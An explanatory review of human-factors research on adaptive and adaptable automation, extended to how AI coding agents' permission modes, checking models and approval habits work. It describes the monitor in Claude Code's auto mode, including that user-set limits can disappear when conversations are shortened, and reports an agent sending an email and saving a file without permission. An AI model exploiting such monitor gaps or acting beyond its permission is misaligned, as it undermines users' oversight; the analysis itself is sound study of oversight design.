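Another experiment produced a result more favourable to letting people choose the level of automation. Thirty-six people trained for three hours on a simulation of a highly automated industrial process, then ran it for four hours, partly in loud noise and partly in quiet. The level of automation changed after particular events for one group and with performance for a second, while people in the third group set it themselves.

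None of the three groups clearly performed better. The people who set the level of automation themselves managed the system more actively than the others and reported more self-confidence. Those whose automation changed with their performance reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than both other groups. This somewhat supports the idea that a performance trigger makes people feel judged, but they may instead have been anxious because they couldn't tell when the next change would come.

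Choosing the level of automation did not make the work harder in this experiment, although it had for Bailey's students with the button. Those students were doing three tasks at once and got only ten seconds of help per press, whereas someone running an industrial process may have time to think about how much to hand over. This experiment doesn't appear to have used yoked partners, so the groups may also have differed in how often the level changed.

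Ruff and Calhoun describe a closer comparison, apparently the one that Kidwell and others published in 2012. Each participant supervised several simulated aircraft under both designs. On some trials the automation of the image-checking task changed with the participant's performance, and on others the participant could change it at any time.

Ruff and Calhoun report that participants who set the level of automation themselves were slightly better at detecting changes elsewhere on the screen but slightly slower at checking images. They suggest that setting the level kept people alert to the unexpected, and that managing it took time. If so, a designer could not get the benefit without the delay, because both come from the same extra task. This study also had no yoked partners.

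The level that people chose depended strongly on their personality. Very outgoing participants tended to choose step 6 on Sheridan's scale, where the computer acts unless the person vetoes it, while less outgoing ones tended to choose step 5, where it needs the person's consent. If the woman is outgoing, she may prefer step 6, which is riskier for somebody who has stopped reading her messages.

People may also need time to get used to a system that responds to them. In *Coadaptive Aiding and Automation Enhance Operator Performance*, participants supervised several remotely piloted aircraft on three days within a week. In one condition their bodily signals switched on automated help, in another they switched it on themselves, and in a third they had no help. The share of targets they dealt with did not differ between conditions on the first two days, but on the third day they did best when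 bodily signals switched on the help.

That finding weakens the case that an adaptive system has no performance advantage, since most of the other experiments lasted a day or less. But it is a single difference on one of three days. The difference was also in how many targets people dealt with, which doesn't show whether they followed the situation better.

### Offering a switch or imposing it

Most of these experiments compare a system that decides on its own with a person who decides without a prompt. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt the same and varied only who made the final decision. Twenty-four US Army aviators did four tasks at once, including tracking a target and answering radio calls. A computer model estimated their workload from the combination of tasks under way. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the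 computer picked the task whose automation would help most, and when it fell below a lower limit, the computer picked one to give back.

In the forced version, the computer made the change at once and the aviator could not reverse it. In the voluntary version, the computer lit up a switch and the aviator decided whether to make the change. Vogl and colleagues call both versions adaptive, but under the definitions used so far the voluntary one is adaptable. Each aviator tried both, once with an extra display that explained the computer's reasoning and once without.

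The researchers froze the simulation at intervals and asked questions, as in Endsley's method. The aviators answered 82 to 85 percent of the comprehension questions correctly when they made the final decision, compared with 57 to 70 percent when the computer imposed its changes. This was the largest effect of who decided, but the questions may exaggerate it. One example was which tasks had been automated in the previous round, which people would naturally remember if they had turned the automation on themselves. On questions about what was on the screen at that moment, the average score was somewhat lower when the aviators made the final decision.

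Aviators also spent less time watching the computer's tasks if they had agreed to hand them over. Vogl and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-placed trust, but it could be a problem if the aim is to keep people attentive. The computer was designed to do its tasks only slightly better than a novice, so its work was worth checking.

The aviators rated their workload between 60 and 62 out of 100 in all four conditions, so being able to accept or refuse the computer's offers of help did not make the work feel harder. Bailey's students had to work out for themselves when they needed help, whereas the computer prompted the aviators. That may explain why choosing was a burden only for the students, although professional pilots may also be better at managing several tasks. The two versions didn't produce identical automation schedules, since an aviator could refuse an offer or accept it late.

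### A robot that changes speed

*Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (Berretta, Tausch and Glogowski, 2025) is the only one of these experiments with a physical machine. In it, 27 people assembled gearboxes with a robot. For one group, the robot adjusted its speed to how close the person was. A second group set the speed with buttons, and for a third the speed never changed.

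People whose robot adjusted itself were the fastest and reported more flow, the feeling of being absorbed in an activity. People with the buttons reported more autonomy but also found the task more demanding. Both groups rated the collaboration better than the group with a fixed speed did. Berretta and colleagues did not test hypotheses set in advance, and they warn that their small sample may hide real effects. They conclude that neither design is consistently better.

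Changing a robot's speed is also a mild form of adaptive automation, because the person fits the same pieces at any speed and no work passes between person and robot. The results are therefore more about the experience of having a robot adjust to you, or adjusting it yourself, than about giving up work and getting it back.

The study's title is a reply to *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*, a 2022 review by Gloria Calhoun, who had worked on the Air Force experiments. According to Berretta and colleagues, she found about ten times as many publications on adaptive automation as on adaptable automation. She argued that researchers should spend less effort on building the best adaptive system and more on testing adaptable ones with efficient controls. Her reasons included trust, transparency and accountability.

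The imbalance matters because a design that few people have tested will have few results in its favour. These experiments can't settle her argument about accountability, which resembles the earlier objection about pilots' authority. Accountability is a reason to give people the choice, even if deciding takes effort, but it doesn't show that having the choice keeps them attentive or maintains their skills.

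### What a group of twelve can show

Several of these experiments found no clear difference in performance between the two designs. Whether that means the designs work equally well depends on how small a difference each experiment could have detected.

If the 36 people in the noise experiment formed three equal groups, each had 12. Researchers often express the difference between two groups in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary. For two groups of 12, the calculation goes like this:

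1. The difference between two averages varies by chance. With 12 people in each group, its standard error, the typical size of that variation, is √(1/12 + 1/12), or about 0.41 standard deviations.
2. To count as significant at the usual 5 percent level, the observed difference must be about 2.07 times the standard error, or 0.85 standard deviations.
3. The true difference has to be larger than that for the experiment to detect it reliably. For an 80 percent chance of a significant result, it must be about 1.2 standard deviations.

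A difference of 1.2 is very large. If one design were that much better, a randomly chosen person using it would outperform a randomly chosen person using the other about four times in five. The table gives the same calculation for other group sizes, and its last column shows how often an experiment would detect a more typical difference of half a standard deviation.

| People in each group | Smallest difference with an 80 percent chance of detection | Chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 |
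|---|---|---|
| 9 (the robot study, if its groups were equal) | 1.4 | 17% |
| 12 (the noise experiment, if its groups were equal) | 1.2 | 22% |
| 18 (each of Bailey's comparisons with yoked partners) | 0.96 | 31% |
| 64 | 0.5 | 80% |
| 130 | 0.35 | 98% |

The noise experiment would therefore probably have missed a difference of half a standard deviation. Its result makes a huge difference between the designs unlikely but provides little evidence about a moderate one. These figures assume a simple comparison of two averages, and more elaborate analyses can detect somewhat smaller differences.

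Significant results from small groups are also less reliable estimates of how large an effect is. Bailey's students with the button rated their workload about 0.9 standard deviations higher than their partners did, close to the smallest difference the experiment was likely to detect. Small experiments tend to reach significance when chance has exaggerated the difference, so the true increase in workload from choosing is probably smaller.

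Experiments in which each person tries every version need fewer participants, because each person serves as their own comparison. Vogl and colleagues used this method, as did the Air Force researchers who directly compared the two designs. It suits studies of attention but not of fading skill, because someone who has lost a skill with one design can't start fresh with the other.

### Pooling the studies

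To get past the limits of small groups, Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies published since 2000 in a meta-analysis. It gives these average effects in roughly the same units as the calculation above:

- an improvement of about 0.35 in performance
- an improvement of about 0.30 in safety and in handling failures
- a reduction of about 0.50 in workload
- an increase of about 0.40 in trust.

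These numbers don't show whether adaptive or adaptable automation is better, because they combine studies of both. Each study compared automation that could change, whether the system or the person changed it, with fixed automation or manual work. Johnson recorded who had authority over the changes in each study, but the paper gives no separate averages for the two designs.

There are reasons to be cautious about the results even as a comparison of flexible and fixed automation. The paper doesn't list the 35 studies, so nobody can check which ones went into which average. Johnson promises standard figures for how much the studies' results differed but doesn't give them. The uncertainty ranges for performance, safety and workload all extend exactly 0.25 either side of the average, which would be a surprising coincidence for three different outcomes.

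Some of the references are also faulty. The paper cites two studies, from 2018 and 2020, as evidence that adaptive systems keep workload moderate, but neither is in the reference list. Kaber and Endsley's 2004 paper is listed under the title of their 1999 paper, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. Johnson also cites the noise experiment as a case in which adaptive and non-adaptive automation did about equally well, but all three groups in that experiment had automation that could change.

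The averages may still be right, and the reduction in workload fits designers' original reason for adaptive systems. But readers can't check the numbers, so the numbers are at most a rough indication that flexible automation helps while people are using it.

None of the studies Johnson reviewed measured whether people kept their skills over the long term, and only two had people do the task by hand after using the automation. One found no difference between people who had used adaptive and static automation, and the other found slightly worse manual performance after adaptive automation. In that study, the automation had handled critical parts of the task and people had practised less.

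### Results for each sense of engagement

The longest direct comparison ran on three days within one week. That is long enough to see whether people follow what is happening, but much too short to see whether someone who has let an assistant handle her bills for three years could go back to handling them herself. The table shows which design did better on each sense of engagement and marks what none of these comparisons measured.

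| Sense of engagement | What researchers looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Recalling gauge readings (Bailey and colleagues) | No clear difference overall, but adaptive switching may help people prone to complacency |
| | Catching faults the computer missed (Bailey and colleagues) | No significant difference |
| | Noticing changes elsewhere on the screen (Ruff and Calhoun) | Slightly better when people set the level |
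| | Understanding the situation (Vogl and colleagues) | Better when people could refuse a change |
| | Still checking the system after months of use | Nobody measured it |
| Competence | Confidence in oneself (the noise experiment) | Higher when people set the level |
| | Doing the task unaided after months of use | Nobody measured it |
| Authority | Feeling autonomous (Berretta and colleagues) | Higher when people set the robot's speed |
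| | Effort of using the authority | Higher for students with a button and no prompt, but not for aviators whom the computer prompted |
| | Still using the authority after months | Nobody measured it |

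## Designs in which the system prompts and the person decides

Adaptable automation relies on people to notice when the level of automation should change. A system can instead prompt them and let them decide, as one version in the Vogl experiment did.

These designs differ in how much the system does before the person decides. The table lists four, from least to most, with the example of an assistant that could return April's bills to the woman.

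| Design | What the assistant does | What happens if she doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|
| Showing | It reports that it paid 31 bills last quarter and that she opened no statements | It keeps paying |
| Suggesting | It offers to leave April's bills to her | It keeps paying |
| Requiring a choice | It asks who should pay April's bills and waits for an answer | Nobody pays them |
| Changing unless stopped | It tells her that she will be paying April's bills unless she objects | She has to pay them |

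People tend to stop reading prompts that come often. Someone who has stopped reading them will get whatever is in the last column, and a summary or a suggestion then achieves nothing. Of the four designs, only the last is adaptive.

### Showing people how they use the machine

Showing people a summary of their own behaviour had some effect in a recent experiment, although it seems a weak way to change behaviour. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, had 704 adults in the UK practise ten fraction problems, then take a six-question test without help. They registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

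One group practised without AI. The other four had an AI assistant that explained how to approach a problem but gave the full answer only on request. Of these four, one had just the assistant, one also got feedback, one also got a reward for using less help, and one got both.

After each problem, the feedback described how the person had used the assistant, explained what this meant for their practice and suggested something to notice about their own understanding. It didn't tell people how much help to ask for. In the two groups with the reward, a correct answer earned 10 points if the person had asked for no more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. In the other groups, every correct answer earned 10 points. The points had no cash value.

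| Group | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Correct answers on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant and reward | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant, feedback and reward | 10% | 64% |

Across the two groups with feedback, people asked for the full answer on about one problem in nine, compared with one in six without feedback. They scored about 66 percent on the test, compared with 60 percent, a difference of a third of a question on a six-question test. The reward had no significant effect on either result.

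The evidence that the feedback helped is borderline. Maier and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. They registered this choice in advance, but ordinary two-sided tests would have narrowly missed significance for both results. The assistant alone also did no clear harm, since people given it scored only slightly lower than people without AI. Maier and colleagues suggest this was because people had to ask for a full answer, and fewer than 40 percent of that group ever did.

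About four in ten people asked for a full answer at least once, with or without feedback. But after getting one, people asked for another on the next problem 70 percent of the time without feedback and 56 percent of the time with it. The feedback seems to have interrupted a habit. It didn't make people significantly better at predicting their own scores, so they may have changed their behavior without getting a clearer idea of their ability.

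The reward made people ask for help on fewer problems, though the drop was not significant for guidance or full answers separately. People who got the reward also found the problems harder than people who got feedback did.

The participants were 39 years old on average and had presumably learned fractions at school, so the practice was partly a refresher, which makes them a better comparison for the woman than students learning something new. But they took the test straight after practising and knew it was coming, whereas she has no test to prepare for. Maier and colleagues recommend feedback for people who are trying to learn, and give a tax return as an example of a task where a complete answer directly serves the user's goal. She may find a note about her fading tax skills useful or nagging, depending on whether she wants to keep them.

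### Suggesting a change and requiring a choice

*Explicit control of adaptive automation under different levels of environmental stress* (Sauer, Kao and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of letting people set the level of automation. Sixty people trained for four hours on a simulation of a highly automated industrial process, then ran it for four hours, partly in loud noise and partly in quiet.

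One group had free choice, one had prompted choice and one had forced choice. Judging by these names, the free-choice group could change the level whenever they liked, the prompted group got reminders to consider a change, and the forced-choice group had to pick a level at certain moments. In the Vogl experiment, "forced" instead meant that the computer imposed the change.

All three designs reduced the harm done by the noise, partly because people chose more automation while it lasted. Forced choice had marginal advantages over the other two, but they are a weak reason to prefer it because the groups were small. If the groups were equal, each had 20 people, and a difference between two of them would have to be about 0.9 standard deviations to have an 80 percent chance of being detected. Everyone could change the level of automation, so the experiment also can't show how people would have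 coped with a fixed level.

There is still reason to expect forced choice to matter, because most people seldom switch levels on their own, and a required choice at least keeps a level from staying in place only because nobody has thought about it. It would have made the woman look at the 200-pound limit that came with her assistant, but she might have tapped whatever option was already selected, and nothing would have required her to go through a year of bills first, as her neighbour did.

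The noise result also concerns relief, since people under strain took more help when they could get it. Re-engagement depends instead on whether a prompt would persuade someone who is comfortable to take work back.

### When to act, ask or do nothing

A system that prompts people needs a rule for deciding when a prompt is worth the interruption. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives one for systems in which either the person or the computer can take the initiative. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the email a user had opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

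The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. If *p* is the probability that the person wants the action, the expected value of acting is

*p* × (value of acting if she wants it) + (1 − *p*) × (value of acting if she doesn't).

The values of asking and of doing nothing follow in the same way.

Suppose the woman's home insurance is up for renewal and her assistant has found a cheaper policy. The assistant has to decide whether to switch to the new policy, ask her first or leave the renewal to her. Horvitz scores outcomes from 0 to 1, but the invented scores here are whole numbers from 0 to 100, which are easier to read.

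| | She wants the assistant to handle it | She would rather do it herself |
|---|---|---|
| It switches the policy | 100 | 0 |
| It asks first | 90 | 80 |
| It does nothing | 40 | 100 |

Asking costs her 10 points when she would have said yes, because she has to read the question and answer it. Suppose that, judging by her past behaviour, the assistant is 95 percent sure that she wants it to handle the renewal:

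1. Switching is worth 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 0 = 95.
2. Asking is worth 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 80 = 89.5.
3. Doing nothing is worth 0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × 100 = 43.

The assistant should therefore switch the policy without asking. With these scores, it should do nothing if *p* is below 29 percent, ask if *p* is between 29 and 89 percent, and act without asking if *p* is above 89 percent.

These thresholds depend on the user's situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the system should be surer before it acts. Doing nothing is worse when the user is in a hurry, so the system should act with less certainty. LookOut let users change the scores or set the two thresholds directly.

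### Adding the value of practice

The scores cover only this renewal, not whether the woman will still be able to judge an insurance policy in five years, when the assistant might pick a bad one. Horvitz's rule can include this if practice has its own value. Suppose doing the whole renewal herself adds 30 points for her future ability, comparing the two policies before she answers adds 10, and letting the assistant switch by itself adds none because she learns nothing.

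| | This renewal only | With the value of practice |
|---|---|---|
| It switches the policy | 95 | 95 |
| It asks first | 89.5 | 99.5 |
| It does nothing | 43 | 73 |

The assistant should now ask however sure it is, because the 10 points of practice offset the 10 points of bother. The threshold below which it should leave the renewal to her rises from 29 to 57 percent.

At 95 percent, the system should hand back the whole renewal only if doing it herself were worth more than 56.5 extra points. This might occasionally be true. If she hasn't compared policies for several years, doing so once could be worth a lot, but doing it again the next month would be worth much less. A system that kept track of this would return the task from time to time, much as Bainbridge proposed for plant operators.

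Any value placed on practice makes acting alone less attractive compared with asking or handing the task back. The size of this change is less certain than its direction, because nobody knows what the real scores should be.

The 10 points for asking also depend on her reading the question. If she approves without looking, she is interrupted without getting any practice, and it would have been better for the assistant to switch the policy without asking.

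An assistant that kept learning from its user's actions, as LookOut did, might also treat each approval as evidence that she wants it to act alone. As she paid less attention and approved more, the probability *p* would rise until the prompts stopped. She could prevent this by giving practice a high enough score, but people often don't notice a skill fading, so she may not see the need.

LookOut treated silence as a refusal. If the user didn't answer its question, it waited a while, apologised and disappeared. That is a good default for scheduling a meeting, but it can be disastrous when something has to happen immediately.

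### When there is no time to ask

Advocates of human-centred automation hold that a person must always have the final say, which rules out levels 6 and above on Sheridan's scale. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, argues that who should have the final say depends on the situation.

His main case is an engine failure during take-off. Pilots calculate a decision speed, V1, before each flight. If an engine fails below V1, they should stop on the runway. Above that speed, they should take off and make an emergency landing. They have only a second or two to notice the alert, work out what it means, decide and begin stopping the aircraft. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can look like an engine failure.

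Inagaki built a probabilistic model of this decision and compared the expected losses when the pilot or the computer decides:

- Well below V1, the pilot should decide.
- Almost at V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed.
- Between these speeds, it depends on the circumstances.

Designers could instead make the decision easier for the pilot. An "engine failure" alert means the pilot should abort the takeoff before V1 and continue after it, so the pilot has to interpret the alert under pressure. A display that showed "Go" or "Abort" would remove that step, and Inagaki's model implies that pilots would need this kind of support to keep authority throughout. But when Inagaki, Takae and Moray tested better displays in 1999, people's decisions were still less accurate than when authority shifted between person and computer.

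Some combat aircraft have a computer that warns the pilot to pull up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If the pilot pulls up hard enough, the computer does nothing more. Otherwise, it takes control and flies the aircraft clear. This seems sensible because the pilot may be unconscious or looking the wrong way.

The Aegis system, which defends warships, has several modes for situations that leave different amounts of time to respond. In one, the operator controls everything. In another, the system prepares the weapon but a person has to press the fire button. In the fully automatic mode, the system also fires, because an attack may arrive before anyone could react.

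A computer that acts unless somebody objects can save time in slower emergencies too. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated the procedure for a burst tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator, comparing steps 5, 6 and 7 on the scale. The expected time was shortest at step 6, where the computer acts unless the operator vetoes it. Workload was lowest at step 7, where it acts and then informs the operator. The operators were simulated too, so the study gives little evidence about whether real ones would notice a wrong action in time to stop it.

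A veto also has to work when somebody tries to use it. Inagaki describes the 1994 crash of an Airbus at Nagoya, in which the pilot accidentally told the autopilot to abandon the landing, then decided to land anyway but didn't follow the procedure for cancelling the command. The autopilot wasn't designed to recognise his pushing on the controls as an attempt to overrule it. It treated the pushing as a disturbance and countered it, so he pushed harder.

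Few of the woman's decisions are as urgent as these. If a fraudster tried to empty her account at three in the morning, the assistant should block the payment and tell her afterwards, because she can release a blocked payment but might never recover a stolen one. She has days to answer most bills and renewals. Inagaki's argument therefore supports letting the assistant act alone to stop the fraud, but not to handle those bills and renewals.

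His take-off model also counts only the losses from one take-off. It leaves out the pilot's future skill, which is reasonable because nobody should practise split-second decisions with passengers on board. Copying that omission into an assistant that makes hundreds of small decisions a year would be a mistake, because the person's loss of practice may be the greatest harm.

### Putting the designs together in air traffic control

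A European project is designing an assistant for air traffic controllers that combines several of these designs. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, describe its three modes:

- In Manual mode, the assistant monitors the situation and informs the controller.
- In Proactive-Light mode, it recommends that it take on a task and waits for the controller to confirm.
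- In Proactive-Strong mode, it starts the task and notifies the controller, who can veto it.

The assistant chooses the mode from the amount of traffic, the controller's tasks and an estimate of the controller's readiness, which may draw on signals such as brain activity. It uses near-term predictions as well as current values, so it can offer help before a busy spell instead of during it. The screen shows who is responsible for each task, what the assistant proposes to do and briefly why.

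The assistant can take on only supporting tasks. The controller always remains responsible for keeping aircraft apart and resolving conflicts between their paths. This limit greatly reduces the harm from a missed veto. Its main purpose is safety, but it also keeps the controller practicing the most important part of the work.

The project's researchers held workshops with experienced controllers to find out which tasks they would hand over, when the mode should change, how far ahead they wanted to see a change and how much explanation they needed. Veyrié and colleagues present the resulting design without claiming that it improves performance. Controllers' opinions are good evidence of what they would accept, but they may not predict performance. People in the Idaho experiment also liked adaptable automation, but they recovered slowly with it when something broke.

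The design gives the controller authority over each task, but the assistant's rules determine how that authority works. Ignoring a proposal counts as refusing it in Proactive-Light mode, while ignoring a notice in Proactive-Strong mode counts as accepting it. If the rules moved tired controllers into Proactive-Strong mode, their silence would count as consent just when they were most likely to miss the notice.

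## How control shifts in current AI assistants and agents

The controllers' assistant is still a design, but many people already use AI agents that ask before taking some actions and take others without asking. An agent here is an AI system that acts for its user, for example by editing files or sending messages, instead of only answering questions. The clearest examples are coding agents, which write software by changing files and running commands on a programmer's computer. The user, the software and the company that makes it can all change how much an agent does without asking.

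### Modes that users set

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has six modes. The table summarises them, based on Anthropic's user guide, *Permission modes*, and adds the nearest step on Sheridan's scale for each.

| Mode | What the agent does without asking | Nearest step |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads files, but asks before most edits, commands and network connections | 5 |
| Accept edits | Also edits files in the folder where it is working | 7 for edits, 5 for most other actions |
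| Plan | Researches and writes a plan, but edits nothing until the user approves it | 5, for the plan as a whole |
| Auto | Most things, after a second AI model has checked the riskier ones | 7 |
| Don't ask | Only what needs no approval or what the user has allowed in advance, and refuses the rest | None |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything, with hardly any checks | 7 |

"Don't ask" doesn't fit on the scale because when the agent refuses work, nobody else does it. It suits runs with no user present.

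Claude Code is adaptable because users can switch between most of the modes during a session by pressing two keys. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, similarly lets users choose whether it asks before any command outside a trusted set, asks only when it needs to leave its sandbox (the closed-off area that limits what it can reach), or never asks.

Users of Claude Code's auto mode can also use ordinary words to set limits, like the "something to avoid" in Miller's list of ways to delegate. If a user tells the agent not to publish anything before she reviews it, the checking model blocks attempts to publish. But the model finds the limit by rereading the conversation at each check, so the limit can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a fixed rule instead.

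In manual mode, a request to approve a command can include an option that approves it and switches the session to auto mode. Unlike the prompts in the previous section, which would help people take work back, this option makes it easy to hand over more just when a request has interrupted them.

### When the software decides to ask

In auto mode, the checking model does most of the approving that the user would do in manual mode. Leaving out some exceptions, it works like this:

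1. Claude Code applies any rules the user has written, such as one that forbids a certain command.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in its working folder.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the checking model, which blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, involve unfamiliar systems or seem to come from hostile text the agent has read.
4. When the model blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way or asks the user.
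5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions again. Approving the action in question restarts auto mode.

The fifth step makes auto mode adaptive, because the software lowers the level of automation by itself. Users can't change the two thresholds. The software responds to trouble in the agent's work, regardless of whether the user has been paying attention. Somebody who has approved nothing for three hours might suddenly have to judge an action that the checking model has repeatedly refused. Bainbridge worried about this kind of takeover, though an agent, unlike an aircraft, can wait for an answer.

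Codex has a comparable option. In OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a separate agent reviews requests to leave the sandbox, while the sandbox stays the same. OpenAI reports that sessions then stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often, and that the reviewing agent approves about 99 percent of what it reviews.

Both designs reduce the user's workload. Auto mode also encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions, which removes another chance for the user to follow the work.

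### When the maker changes the default

Anthropic first offered auto mode as an option that users had to switch on. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. People who had already chosen another mode kept it, although Anthropic would ask some of them once whether to switch. On 22 October Anthropic said it would make the same change the following week in most of its other apps on those plans. Employers can set the starting mode for their staff or turn auto mode off.

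This kind of change fits none of the three types of automation. Anthropic, which designed the system, raised the level of automation while people were using it. People who had never picked a mode went from approving actions themselves to having software approve them. They saw a notice and could switch back with a key press. But an assistant's maker can now change the level for a person who never opens the settings, like the woman with the 200-pound limit.

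### Five levels and no route between them

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as how far its developers designed it to operate without involving the user. It describes five levels, each named after the user's role. The table applies them to the woman's insurance renewal.

| Level | The user's role | The insurance renewal |
|---|---|---|
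| 1 | Operator | She compares policies, and the assistant summarises a document when she asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and she can edit the assistant's plan or take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The assistant plans and does the work and asks for her preferences, but she may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The assistant does the work and needs her approval |
| 5 | Observer | The assistant switches the policy while she looks on |

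In Feng and colleagues' example, the agent's model, tools and task stay the same and only the user's role changes. A very capable agent can therefore work at level 1 if its developers want it to. Feng and colleagues suggest the first two levels for people who want to build a skill, since users still do part of the work at those levels. The step from level 2 to level 3 may matter most for someone trying to stay in practice, because they go from doing some of the work to commenting on it.

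The framework doesn't cover who moves a user from one level to another, or when. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a deliberate decision by the developer, which comes close to static automation. They also propose that an outside body issue certificates stating how autonomously an agent behaves. But a Claude Code user can go from approver to something like observer by pressing two keys, the software can make her an approver again, and Anthropic can change her starting level. A certificate for such a product would have to list both the level and who can change it.

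Benchmarks have a similar gap. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents at five levels of human involvement, each fixed for a whole run. Agents working as equal partners with a person completed up to 65.4 percent of the tasks they had failed alone. Giving the person more control than that brought smaller gains and sometimes losses. In one flight-booking example, the agent succeeded either way but took 50 percent more turns with the person leading than as an equal partner. The benchmark gives its human participants set personas, so it provides little evidence about how attentive real people would be.

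### Pausing for sensitive information

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, tested an agent that changes level by itself. They gave 450 people in the US an agent that wrote messages for them in a group chat, either a work meeting or a family discussion of travel plans. AI agents played the colleagues and relatives. Beforehand, participants had supplied real personal information, including things they didn't want the others to know. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned them to one of three versions:

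- With no autonomy, the agent wrote each message but sent it only after the participant had approved or edited it.
- With full autonomy, the agent sent everything and the participant could only watch.
- With what Zhang and colleagues call risk-contingent autonomy, the agent sent messages by itself but held back any that seemed to contain sensitive information until the participant approved.

A separate AI model decided when to hold a message back by listing the potentially sensitive information in the situation and checking whether the message contained any of it. This makes the third version adaptive automation triggered by a critical event. The agent could have sent the message, but the software switched from acting alone to asking for consent. This resembles the aircraft that starts its defences when it detects anti-aircraft radar, except that the event gives the person a decision instead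 of taking one away.

People whose agent paused reported less concern about privacy (0.79 points lower) and more trust (0.49 points higher) than people who approved every message. Full autonomy didn't differ significantly from no autonomy on either measure. The experiment also varied how much personal information the agent could use. On the usual reading of the statistical model, the 0.79- and 0.49-point differences apply to agents with access to everything, which worried people most. When the agent paused, wider access caused a smaller rise in concern and a smaller drop in trust.

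People with the pausing agent were better at spotting leaks of private information than people who approved every message, even though more trust can mean less checking. They also felt more in control. Every version showed the same on-screen reminder about sensitive information, so the reminder doesn't explain the difference. People may notice a request more when they get few of them.

The study took 12 to 15 minutes, so it can't show whether people would still read rare requests carefully after months of them. It also compared an adaptive agent only with two fixed levels, not with an adaptable version that let participants choose when the agent asked. And an agent like this one sends whatever its detector misses, without giving the user a chance to stop it.

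### Regret after delegating

A system that asks the user about only certain actions has to ask about the right ones. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. The students rated each task from 1 to 5, and the table shows the average ratings.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
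|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Writing and sending an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Comparing three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Planning a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Checking which file to hand in | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students commented that the agent had sent the email without asking. One had told it to send the email and still thought it should have stopped first. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, in which the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without permission. In the planning task, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file they hadn't asked for.

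Pochampally and colleagues think the students wanted to approve the email because sending it couldn't be undone and another person would see it. The researchers rate the file check as the task with the highest stakes, yet few students wanted the agent to ask first. The comparison between the two tasks is weak, because in the file check the agent only picked out a file and left the student to hand it in. The email also got the lowest rating for success, so some of the lost trust may come from a worse result. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks differ in several ways. Their advice to let people set different permissions for different types of action still seems sensible, and it is a simple form of the delegation that Miller describes.

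They also summarise a study by Adam and colleagues on who starts the delegation. People who handed over a task themselves felt more in control and were more satisfied. When the system started the handover, people could react against it, as they often do when they feel someone is limiting their freedom.

This seems to conflict with the group-chat experiment, in which people felt more in control when the software decided when to involve them. The difference may be due to the direction of the change, since Adam and colleagues studied tasks passing from person to machine, while the chat agent passed decisions back to the person. If so, the woman might resent an assistant that takes over her bills uninvited, but not one that stops to ask about an odd invoice. An experiment could test this by varying both the direction of the change and who starts it.

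### What people do with approval settings

The students rated their wish to approve important actions at 4.60 out of 5, but people who get approval requests approve nearly all of them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent. Most requests are probably harmless, so this alone doesn't prove that people are careless. But users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents. Some of the gap may arise because users have to reject a plan to ask for changes. People can also judge a plan, which they often can't do with a single command.

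Users also change their settings so that they are asked for approval less often. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips nearly all checks. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its internal users had a similarly broad rule, which let Codex run any command beginning with "python".

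These habits change with experience. In February 2026 Anthropic published measurements from Claude Code. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users automatically approved every action in about 20 percent of sessions, and that this share rose with experience. Learn Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a summary of the study, reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Experienced users may have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which would be a reasonable way to supervise.

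There are other explanations. Anthropic notes, in text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that Claude Code started in manual mode at the time, so some users may just have been setting it up to their liking. People who reach hundreds of sessions also differ from those who give up after ten.

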